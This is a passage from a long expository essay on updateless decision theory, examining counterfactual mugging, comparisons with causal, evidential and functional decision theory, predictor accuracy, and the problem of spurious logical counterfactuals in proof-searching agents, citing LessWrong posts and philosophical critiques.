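# Does updateless decision theory let an agent act as if it could teleport between possible situations?

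## What updateless decision theory asks, and the charge against it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, and carries that plan out even after learning that the plan's rewards lie in a course of events that did not happen. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, before the theory had its name.

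A branch is one of the ways things could have gone. If someone tosses a coin, heads is one branch and tails is another. The actual branch is the one that the agent's observations show it to be in. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the branches before it observes anything. When the agent updates, it revises those probabilities based on what it has observed, giving zero probability to any branch inconsistent with the observation. A situation is a point at which the agent has certain observations and must act. A policy is a rule that covers every situation, such as "Take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it." An act is what the agent does in one situation, such as taking the umbrella this morning.

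When an updateful agent sees rain, it revises its probabilities, ranks its acts and takes an umbrella. An updateless agent ranks whole policies by its prior, and the best policy also has it take an umbrella when it rains. The two agents can choose differently when what an agent would do in one branch affects what happens in another.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case of this kind comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which appeared on LessWrong about five months before Dai's post, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a perfectly honest being, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. The agent will get nothing in return. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega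 can work out what the agent would do on tails even if the coin lands heads and it never asks.

| Policy | Tails (Omega asks) | Heads (Omega pays if it predicted payment) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before any observation (*ex ante*), paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. Once the agent has seen tails and updated, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, but the agent has raised the probability of tails from one half to one and lowered that of heads from one half to zero, which reverses the ranking.

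Nesov closed off the easy ways out. The agent first hears of the game when the coin is already down, so it has had no chance to sign a contract that would bind it to pay. It will never meet Omega again. Some readers believe that every outcome of a quantum event happens in some world or other, and for their benefit he stipulated that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming bulk of those worlds, so that there is no crowd of heads-side counterparts collecting $10,000. He then asked whether giving up $100 for "only counterfactual benefit" can count as winning. (The puzzle may not have been entirely new. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had in 2007 reported a similar case, which he had from Joshua Von Korff.)

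Another commenter offered an everyday version of the case. A lottery promoter comes to your house with the last two tickets, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Do you owe Bob the $100? Two readers thought so, one because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others replied that you have a friendship with Bob to maintain and a reason to encourage him to do the same again, and that nobody had made your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him. These replies seem right, and Nesov's case differs on each point. The agent has no friendship with Omega and expects no second round, and the whole $10,000 depends on what it would do on tails.

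According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, "it is generally agreed" that an agent able to commit itself before the toss should do so. People disagree about what an agent should do if it made no commitment and now sees that the coin has landed tails.

### Why causal and evidential agents refuse

Philosophers have mostly argued over two theories, both usually updateful. In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the difference to a single term. Suppose the world has some state *s* that the agent cannot see. Both theories average the utility of an act *a* over the possible values of *s*. EDT weights each value by P(*s*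 | *a*), its probability given the act, while CDT uses the unconditional probability P(*s*), because it holds that an act is no reason to change one's beliefs about things the act does not cause.

Newcomb's problem is the usual illustration. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and is otherwise empty. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. A CDT agent takes both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

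Despite that result, the EDT agent refuses to pay Omega, even though it takes predictions into account. Having seen tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, and on tails Omega pays nothing regardless of what Omega predicted. Paying is still excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment, but that prediction has value only on heads, which the agent has ruled out.

EDT and CDT differ on whether to commit to paying before the agent learns how the coin fell. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* imagines that Omega takes a detailed scan of the agent and bases its prediction on that. An EDT agent will commit at any time before it learns the result, so long as it regards its choice as correlated with the scan's. A CDT agent will commit only before the scan, when its commitment can still causally affect the prediction. After the scan it refuses, even if it hasn't learned the result. (All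 this assumes the agent is sure that it is not itself the simulation in Omega's prediction.) Both agents are therefore dynamically inconsistent, because they would pay to commit early to choices they would not make when the time came. UDT is meant to remove this inconsistency.

### The updateless rule

A UDT agent leaves out the revision. The simplest statement of the rule follows Benja's *SUDT*, a toy version of the theory that its author, a LessWrong contributor, devised for working through problems like this one. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

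V(π) = Σ P(*b*) × U(*b*, π)

where the sum runs over all branches *b*, P(*b*) is the prior probability of the branch, and U(*b*, π) is the utility of what happens in that branch if π is the agent's policy. For counterfactual mugging this gives the $4,950 and $0 of the table. Put P(*b* | tails) in place of P(*b*) and the same sum gives −$100 and $0.

Two parts of that line are contentious. The first is that P(heads) stays at a half after the agent has seen tails. The second, which is easier to miss, is that U(heads, pay) is $10,000 even though nobody asks the agent to pay on heads. The utility of a branch depends on the entire policy, including instructions for situations that the branch does not contain. Benja concedes that his formalism does not mark this dependence, which makes it hard to see from the formula alone why anyone would object.

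Dai's original version instead asks readers to imagine being a program, S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S inside it. For each possible output, S works out what would logically follow if it returned that output on input X. Any part of the universe that runs S, or an equivalent program, on X would get the same output. S judges what follows using a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings Dai left unspecified. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

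Dai's own worked example was counterfactual mugging. With the coin sides matched to the table above, the world program starts the agent with $100. On tails it calls S and deducts $100 if the answer is "give". On heads it calls Omega's prediction of S on tails and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". If the intuition subroutine finds that S answering "give" makes Omega predict "give", then giving leaves an average balance of $5,050 and refusing leaves $100, which is the familiar difference of $4,950. S never sets the probability of heads to zero. Dai lets S ignore a branch only if the branch never calls S with the present input and is logically independent of S's output. S can't ignore the heads branch because, although that branch never calls S with the present input, it logically depends on S's output.

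The agent still responds to evidence. Dai showed this with a second example, in which someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, S states its probability that the next ball is red and is scored for accuracy. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, so after one red draw S answers 4/9. A Bayesian who updated at every draw would give the same answer. S takes the observations as inputs and responds to them, but it never uses them to remove branches from the list.

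The following year, Dai found a flaw in his first version. It picks one output for one input, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, while also simulating what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. The agent should obviously ask for $20, but if it considers only its answer to heads, it may, depending on its prior, expect its counterpart on tails to say $10, which would make $10 the better reply. Dai's fix, UDT1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Of the four policies here, $20 on both sides is worth $20, $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the two mixed ones are worth nothing.

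McAllister (2011) wrote out the two versions side by side in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let E be a complete history of everything the agent cares about, U(E) the utility of that history, and M the mathematical intuition, which returns a probability.

UDT1: on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1: find the policy *f* that maximises Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), then on input X return *f*(X)

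In UDT1.1 the search for a policy does not involve the input. The agent could finish the search before observing anything, and would then need the observation only to look up the action the policy assigns to it. In counterfactual mugging the two versions of UDT lead to the same action, since the agent acts in only one situation.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, is closely related to UDT, and Dai has described it as a variant. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, taking into account everything that runs or predicts that procedure. The two theories differ in how they reason about outputs that the procedure does not produce. FDT uses something like a causal diagram in which the procedure's output is a node. According to Soares, Dai still wants a theory that uses ordinary conditional probabilities,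 extended to logical facts.

### The charge

To a critic, the agent that hands over $100 when the coin shows tails behaves as if it might still end up in the heads branch. This objection can be pictured in terms of teleportation. The agent pays in the tails branch for a reward that exists only in the heads branch, which would make sense if it could teleport there to collect it.

Taken literally, the picture is wrong, and no proponent defends it. Nesov tells the reader that you will "never see" the $10,000. Benja holds that updating is right for beliefs, and objects only to using the updated probabilities to make the choice. A UDT agent offered an ordinary side bet on how the coin landed will bet on tails, because the policy of betting on whatever one sees never loses. The agent knows which situation it is in, so if the charge has force, it must concern what the agent does with that knowledge.

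Some philosophers would resolve the dispute by saying that the two sides are answering different questions, one about which policy is best and the other about which act is best now. *Coherent Care* attributes this position to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's critique of FDT. On this view, paying is the better policy, but an agent that refuses to pay on tails makes no mistake. *Coherent Care* rejects this view, arguing that an agent just is a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, so one cannot assess the policy and the acts in isolation. Separating the two questions is also not much help to the agent, which still has to pay or refuse.

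The teleportation picture runs together several complaints, and a critic can accept some of them without the others.

One objection is about influence. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging explains the UDT verdict by saying that the decision "can influence both" branches. Taken literally, the critic finds this incredible, since nothing travels from a tails world to a heads world. Proponents answer that Omega's model of the agent connects the two branches, though CDT agents do not count that connection as an effect of the act.

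Another critic might grant the connection and ask why the agent should care. In a comment under *SUDT*, a reader described an agent whose utility function gives no weight to what happens in worlds it does not occupy. That agent follows Benja's formula exactly, yet refuses to sacrifice anything for the other branch. Benja replied that it is not a decision theory's job to choose values. That is fair, but it means the formula alone cannot establish that anyone should pay. In the same thread, Dai wrote that he was not totally sure UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because it does not fit with selfishness. He later observed in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming an agent without such self-centred values.

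Another complaint is that the agent throws away information. A commenter under Nesov's post asked, "Why are you using your old prior instead of your current posterior?" The discussion was about a second being, No-mega, that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent starts with probability *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Once Omega has appeared beyond doubt, an updateful agent disregards No-mega. A UDT agent that began with *p* at 0.4 still refuses, because of a being it now knows it has not met. This seems at least as odd as paying, and here the oddity comes from the prior alone.

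A more technical complaint concerns the suppositions themselves. S is a fixed program that returns one output on a given input, so asking what would happen if it returned the other means supposing something logically impossible, a *counterpossible*. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's work, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that FDT depends on such suppositions but doesn't explain how to evaluate them. Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine leaves the same gap. The problem is worse if Omega replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi, a variant also described on LessWrong, because the branch that would have paid is then mathematically impossible too.

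Lastly, the critic may doubt that anything could carry out the reasoning. An agent that makes twenty yes-or-no observations before a single yes-or-no choice has 1,048,576 possible situations, and so 2^1,048,576 policies to compare, a number more than 300,000 digits long. For each policy, it needs the probability of every complete history of the world. Dai did not claim to have a method for this. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and described his use of expected utility for it as a placeholder.

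## How an act in one branch can settle what happens in another

Nothing travels from a tails world to a heads world. The critic who finds the influence incredible is right about that, but UDT doesn't need anything to travel between them. The easiest way to see why is to follow, line by line, the program that Dai wrote for counterfactual mugging in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

### Two calls to one function

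Dai did not specify how Omega's predictor works. The version below uses the simplest possible predictor, which runs the agent's decision function and takes the output as its prediction. The numbers are changes in the agent's wealth.

```
def S(observation):
    return "pay"

def omega_predict(f, observation):
    return f(observation)

def world(coin):
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
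            return -100
    if coin == "heads":
        if omega_predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            return 10000
    return 0
```

S stands for whatever reasoning the agent goes through before it acts. Only the result matters here, so a single line will do.

When `world("tails")` runs, the program calls S on the observation "tails", S returns "pay", and the result is −100. When `world("heads")` runs, nobody asks the agent for anything, but the program calls the predictor, which passes "tails" to S. S again returns "pay", and the result is 10,000. Changing "pay" to "refuse" in S makes both runs return 0.

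Neither run reads anything from the other. You could run the heads case on one computer and the tails case on another ten years later, or never, and the heads case would still return 10,000. The results change together because both runs evaluate the same function on the same input, just as two unconnected calculators give the same answer for 7 × 8.

Omega's program needs to agree with S only on the input "tails", so it doesn't have to be a copy of S or equivalent to it. Dai allowed for looser logical relationships, such as a program that outputs only the first bit of S's answer, or one that agrees with S on some inputs but not others.

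In a physical world, something must take the place of the second call. Omega must have a model of the agent (a brain scan, a copy of its source code, or perhaps just knowledge from long acquaintance) that would have been different if the agent were disposed to refuse, and its payment must depend on that model. By ordinary causation, the agent's makeup before the toss shaped the model, which shaped the prediction, which determines the payment. The same makeup also produces the agent's act on tails, but handing over the $100 does not cause Omega to pay the $10,000.

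The same dependence can arise without an unrealised branch. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider two identical deterministic agents who play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns some probability *q* to its twin cooperating and treats that probability as fixed. Its expected payoff is then 2*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever *q* is. But the two agents run the same program, so they must act alike, and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Someone who accepts this reasoning accepts that one act can settle another without causing it. They may still object to counterfactual mugging, where the second agent is a model in a branch that never happened.

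### How good the predictor has to be

Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*, whether the agent would pay or refuse. A policy of paying earns $10,000 on heads with probability *p* and costs $100 on tails. A policy of refusing earns the $10,000 on heads only if Omega predicts wrongly.

V(pay) = ½ × *p* × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 5,000*p* − 50

V(refuse) = ½ × (1 − *p*) × 10,000 = 5,000(1 − *p*)

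Paying wins ex ante when 5,000(2*p* − 1) > 50, that is, when *p* is above 0.505.

| Accuracy *p* | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the prize is a hundred times the payment. If Omega asked for $5,000, *p* would have to exceed 0.75.

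Dai's condition was that giving must make a prediction of giving more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With these stakes, Omega must be more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment from an agent that would pay than from one that wouldn't. Omega can have a good track record without meeting this condition. If 95 people in a hundred would pay, and Omega predicts payment from everybody, it is right 95% of the time. But its prediction doesn't vary with the agent, so UDT says to keep the $100.

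A predictor with accuracy *p* in both directions is equivalent to one that reads the agent perfectly with probability 2*p* − 1 and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. Soares has used this kind of split to argue that anyone who rejects the verdict of theories like FDT for imperfect predictors has to reject it for perfect ones too, because there is no dispute about what to do when the predictor is guessing. (He said he had jotted down the proof and not checked it by machine.) If he is right, it's no use objecting that real predictors are unreliable. The formula already accounts for unreliability, which lowers the value of paying without changing the principle.

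If we remove the predictor and rewrite the heads case to return 10,000 unconditionally, S no longer appears in the heads branch. A policy of paying is then worth $50 less than a policy of refusing, so UDT refuses, as do CDT and EDT. A UDT agent would give nothing to a stranger who says "I'd have given you $10,000 if this coin had landed heads, now give me $100" unless the stranger's generosity depended on what the agent would do.

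The teleportation picture fits this poorly. An agent that believed it could get into the heads branch would want to go whenever there was money there, whether or not anyone had modelled it. A UDT agent's act can settle what happens in the heads branch only if someone has modelled the agent.

The formula takes *p* as given, but an agent in the world would have to work it out. Soares and Fallenstein think that cases like this don't need a perfect predictor, contrary to a common misconception, and give the example of programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether their creation will cooperate with them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, against an opponent who matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. But they also ask how the agent could find out that some process in its surroundings is tracking its algorithm. The other program might be in a different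 language or deliberately obscured. Exact copies would be hard to detect, and imperfect models harder still. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for detecting either.

### Dancing for money

Abram Demski showed how easily an agent can get this wrong in *The Happy Dance Problem*, a post whose ideas he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The case contains no predictor. An agent may receive some money, and if it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. No money is worth $0, money without a dance $1,000, and money with a dance $900. The agent expects to dance if it receives the money, and its prior is 0.5 for no money, 0.4 for money and a dance, and 0.1 for money and no dance. Obviously, it should take the money and not dance.

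An updateless agent has to evaluate the policy "if there is money, dance". A natural way to do that is to condition on the statement being true. In elementary logic, this statement is false only when there is money and the agent doesn't dance. Conditioning removes that case, which has probability 0.1, and rescales the rest. The probability of money and a dance becomes 0.4/0.9 = 0.444, for an expected value of $400. Conditioning on "if there is money, don't dance" instead removes the 0.4 probability of money and a dance. The probability of money without a dance becomes 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, for an expected value of $166.67. The first policy has the higher expected value, so the agent dances.

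The reasoning went wrong because refusing to dance eliminated most of the worlds with money and none of the worlds without it. Money therefore looked less likely after a refusal, as if dancing caused it to be there. An agent that reasoned this way would give up $100 to make the money more probable, even though the money was already in front of it. Critics of updateless reasoning are right to object to this case, and nobody should want to defend it.

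An earlier attempted fix leaves the probability of money at 0.5 and changes only the probability of dancing given money, setting it to one or zero. Dancing is then worth $450 and keeping still $500, which is correct. But the fix fails on the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, in which Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Whether the money appears then depends on the agent's policy. Holding the probability of money fixed leaves out this dependence, so the agent takes both boxes.

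Demski argues that the prior doesn't contain enough information to tell the two problems apart. He proposes adding facts about what the agent's code does on each possible input, so that "This agent would dance if it saw money" is true or false even in a world where no money appears. The table shows two ways to fill in these facts consistently with his numbers. In the second, a predictor gives the money to agents it expects to dance, and it is right 80% of the time.

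| | No predictor | Predictor, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Would dance, gets money | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Would dance, gets no money | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Would not dance, gets money | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Would not dance, gets no money | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of a policy of dancing | $450 | $720 |
| Value of a policy of keeping still | $500 | $200 |

In both columns, the probability is 0.5 for no money, 0.4 for money with a dance, and 0.1 for money without a dance. The right policy differs between the columns, but someone who recorded only the money and the dances could never tell which column they were in.

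Dai commented that he would have written the new facts as S('M') = 'H', a plain statement about what the code S outputs on the input M, and asked what the extra notation was for. It is harder to explain how the agent comes to believe in the first column or the second. Demski admits that he doesn't know, and that this leaves his new counterfactuals almost as mysterious as writing down the effects of each policy by hand. Dai guessed that the correlation comes from the part of Omega's computation that analyses S, and that a proper theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that more computing would settle) would produce it. That seems to be the right place to look. An updateless agent will dance for money if it is wrong about where in the world its own code matters, so it evidently needs an account of that as well as a prior over events and a rule for averaging.

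### Who is doing the controlling

Proponents have sometimes described the dependence in dramatic terms. In *can you control the past*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, far apart and receiving identical inputs. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever the first writes on its board will also appear on the other's. Carlsmith concludes that you can write on whiteboards light-years away, which he calls a kind of magic and extremely weird. He argues that this control also extends across time, so that if someone copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday, your choice fixes what the Monday copy was always going to do. He denies that this changes the past in the way you can change the contents of your fridge, but he thinks "control" is a fair word for it.

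Soares replied that the apparent magic comes from assuming that "you" refers to one body. If two bodies run the same mind on the same inputs, he thinks there is no further fact about which of them is you. On this view, you are in both places, and when you write, you write in both, without any influence passing between them.

Soares also separates a person from their decision algorithm, which is much smaller. Omega may easily predict whether someone takes one box without being able to predict what they will draw on a whiteboard. In that case Omega has run only the algorithm. So Soares believes that his decision procedure controls what follows wherever something runs it, including at times before his own decision, but not that he, with all his memories and quirks, can control the past.

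Carlsmith expected the case to keep feeling magical to him because he identifies with the whole self. If his algorithm were also running in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, he would still feel that he was controlling something other than himself. Soares offered the comparison of two people in one room playing a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting the stag together, though either can safely catch a hare alone. Both do the same simple calculation and go for the stag. In his view, the calculation determines what both players do without either controlling the other. Carlsmith found this coherent and suspected that the remaining disagreement was about the best way to talk.

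Soares's wording is better for counterfactual mugging because it matches the program. S("tails") determines the results in both branches, and the agent on tails does not reach into the heads branch. A proponent can therefore agree with the critic that nothing crosses between branches. But this doesn't explain why the person holding the $100 should act on behalf of S rather than themselves.

### Supposing that a program had done otherwise

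Carlsmith had said that it makes no sense to consider one twin cooperating while the other defects, since that outcome isn't possible. A commenter under *can you control the past* replied that mutual cooperation and mutual defection aren't both possible either, because only one of them is consistent with the program that has already been copied.

The two-call program has the same problem. The trace above compared two versions of S, one that returns "pay" and one that returns "refuse". An engineer choosing which version to install can make that comparison without philosophical difficulty, but the agent on tails is already running one of them. If it is running the paying version, then "S returns *refuse* on tails" is a counterpossible, as false as 7 × 8 = 54, and the agent still has to work out what would follow from it.

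Much of decision theory avoids this by treating the agent as separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents dualistic, because they sit outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI is uncomputable and every environment it considers is computable, so none of those environments can contain it. A dualistic agent can suppose it gives any output without contradicting its model of the environment. In counterfactual mugging, however, the environment contains the agent's code, inside Omega on the heads side.

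Conditioning on the act, as EDT does, doesn't easily solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act the agent won't take, and probabilities conditional on those acts are undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't fix this. Suppose an agent is almost certain to choose badly and will choose well only if a cosmic ray hits its circuits. Conditional on choosing well, it has been damaged and ought to pay for a reset, so the good act can look worse than the bad one.

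In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev found a way for a program to reason about its own alternatives even though it has access to its complete source code. The agent in his *What a reduction of "could" could look like* searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I output A, the world returns U". It then outputs the A with the largest U it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it quickly proves that taking one box returns $1,000,000 and taking two returns $1,000, so it takes one box.

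Most of the premises in these proofs are false, because the agent outputs only one thing. The method works because the agent makes the premise of the chosen statement true by acting on it. If the agent refuted one of the other premises, it could then prove that the act in question leads to an enormous payoff, since anything follows from a contradiction. It would then perform the act it had proved it would not perform, which can't happen if the system of arithmetic is sound. So as long as arithmetic is consistent and the search is long enough to finish the argument, the agent never proves that its alternatives are impossible.

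### Five dollars or ten

Whether that argument is safe depends on how the agent searches for proofs and when it stops. In the usual example, which *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* also uses, the agent A chooses between $5 and $10. A looks for proofs about what it gets from each choice, and acts on the first pair of results that lets it compare the two. It should take the $10, but it can end up taking the $5.

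1. Consider the sentence "If A takes the $5 it gets $5, and if A takes the $10 it gets $0." Suppose A's search comes across a proof of it before anything else.
2. A compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The first half of the sentence is then true. So is the second, because A does not take the $10, and in elementary logic an "if" with a false premise is true whatever comes after it.
4. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and A, which has its own source code, can prove that much.
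5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof that step 1 supposed does exist.

Every step of the proof is valid, and arithmetic has proved nothing false. But the second half is wrong as a description of what would happen if A took the $10, and it escapes refutation only because A believed it and so didn't take the $10. The literature calls proofs like this spurious. Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger, built a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent checks any proof it receives, so a malicious proof-finder can't fool it with an invalid one. Instead, the proof-finder gives it a valid proof that the worse act is best, and the agent takes that act.

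Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2, and an agent that relies on a module that estimates the probability of logical statements. The module gives 99% to "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes act 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take act 1, so scoring the module on accuracy wouldn't reveal the error.

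Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied a partial fix for proof-searching agents that know too much about themselves. According to Soares and Fallenstein, he showed that a suitably designed agent finds the best policy that has a provable outcome. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the one under consideration. If it could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could prove that the policy led to the best outcome, and would adopt it, which is a contradiction. But this protects the agent only when it reasons about itself. If the same procedure is used to find the best output for a program that always outputs "Low", where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, it may select Medium. It can prove that the program never outputs Medium, and so it can prove that Medium would yield 3.

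Spurious conditionals can also arise without the agent proving that it won't do something. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which act 2 pays 5, while act 1 pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10. If the agent does take act 1, then such a proof exists. Arithmetic can also verify that the agent took act 1, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so act 1 pays 0. The conditional "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0" is therefore a theorem. Yet arithmetic is presumably consistent, and almost anybody would say that act 1 would have paid 10.

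*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* gives a more everyday example. A clever professor considers slashing his own tyres. He knows that he does things for good reasons, so if he slashed them, he must have had an excellent reason, perhaps a perfect excuse for missing something he dreaded. It doesn't follow that slashing them now would be a good idea. The post proposes giving the agent an explicit pointer to itself, to distinguish what it would infer from learning that it had acted from what would happen if it acted here and now. This is the right distinction to want, but the examples above suggest that it is hard to derive from logic alone.

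### What Schwarz wants to know

These problems apply to one way of making UDT precise. Schwarz complained that FDT has not been made precise at all on this point, and he supports the complaint with three specific worries in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Mathematicians sometimes assume something false in order to refute it. In such proofs, whatever can be derived from the assumption counts as following from it, and everything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood. Supposing, falsely, that FDT recommends taking both boxes would therefore imply both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

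He also worries that the agent's probabilities would not be probabilities in the standard sense. An agent that makes such a supposition presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Its probabilities then no longer respect logical entailment, so theorems that assume standard probabilities cannot support the theory.

The last is about scope. A supposition about one event at one time is fairly well understood, but "the function outputs A on this problem" isn't limited to a time or a place. Suppose the function in fact outputs B on this problem and B′ on some other problem. If we suppose that it outputs A on this one, does it still output B′ on the other? If not, the agent might choose an act here because of what a different act would achieve in an unrelated problem.

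*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, argues that if you are free to cooperate or defect, you also control the algorithm your twin implements, because it is the same algorithm. But it concedes that FDT "does face new conceptual problems of its own". Soares and Fallenstein, who also defend this approach, wrote that no satisfactory account of these counterfactuals existed, and were unsure whether the questions were meaningful.

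Still, the complaint doesn't undermine the claim that the branches depend on each other. The engineer who compares two versions of S arrives at $4,950 without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz in effect suggests that the agent do the same by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". That is an ordinary contingent claim, since agents who choose A are possible. He can't see why FDT's authors insist on an agent that is certain it follows FDT and remains certain throughout.

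### Three ways to avoid the impossible

One way to avoid reasoning about an impossible world is to use conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals, as Dai prefers. Until the agent has finished deliberating, it doesn't know what S returns on tails, so it gives both answers some probability and can condition on either. "If S returns *pay*, Omega has probably predicted payment" is then a statement about evidence.

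This version also copes better with imperfect predictors. Suppose two agents both try to follow UDT but approximate it with different shortcuts, so that strictly they run different algorithms. If one agent imagines intervening on its own output, the other's output doesn't change, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against this near-twin. If it instead conditions on its own output, it learns something about what the near-twin will do and can cooperate. The same reasoning applies when Omega is a shrewd psychologist without a perfect copy of S. But conditioning brings back the difficulties of EDT, as Soares and Fallenstein warned. The agent has to remain uncertain of its own act while it deliberates, and its evidence about unlikely acts may come mostly from worlds where a cosmic ray has hit it.

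Jessica Taylor has proposed instead that the source code should vary with the policy. Imagine a robot that learns that its code is A, does X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. On the usual view, it has to imagine code A returning Y, which is impossible. Taylor answers that if the robot had done Y, its programmers would have written different code, say B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. This adds to Schwarz's suggestion a history that is consistent all the way back.

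The agent's history may matter too much. One critic of the proposal imagined an agent that has faced the $5 and $10 choice many times and has learned that going left always pays $10. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world that produced an agent that goes right despite that experience. Such worlds may be strange, and in some of them going right may pay $100. The agent could then keep going right because of a payoff that exists only in those imagined worlds. Taylor replied that the standard approach requires a stranger supposition, that a perfect optimiser picks the worse option with its code unchanged. She also said that her theory was not yet well worked out, but that it had the advantage that no contradiction prevented working it out. That is an advantage, but the objection shows that a consistent alternative can still be the wrong one to consult.

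Chris Leong starts from determinism. If each brain state leads to exactly one choice, a different choice requires a different brain state, and so a different past. One can usually ignore this, but not when Omega has examined the brain. Leong therefore traces what each choice implies all the way back in time, which gives one complete, consistent universe per choice. The decision then becomes a choice among these universes by an imagined chooser outside them. In Newcomb's problem, this chooser prefers the universe where the agent takes one box and finds a million to the one where the agent takes both and gets a thousand.

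Academic philosophers who aren't committed to UDT also worry about predetermined acts, and not all of them extend an act's consequences to earlier events. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment judges an option by what happens in possible worlds where the agent takes it and every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect stays as it actually is. Omega's prediction is such a fact, so this test would seem to hold it fixed.

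Leong's method lets the prediction vary with the agent's choice, and it explains this dependence without supposing anything impossible. But he left counterfactual mugging for another occasion, and it isn't clear whether the method would lead an agent to pay. Each of his universes is complete, so the coin in it has already landed one way. Once the agent has seen tails, the outside chooser compares two tails universes and prefers the one in which the agent keeps its $100. To favor paying, the chooser would have to rank policies across both results of the toss and count the $10,000 in a heads universe that the agent has already ruled out.

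## Whether a branch that did not happen exists or matters

A critic can accept that one function settles the result in both branches and still refuse to pay. The agent's answer helps determine what Omega would have done on heads, but the coin landed tails, and the critic holds that nobody exists in the heads branch. If we listed everyone who exists after the toss, with what each of them gained or lost, the list would include the agent's loss of $100 but no gain of $10,000 for anyone.

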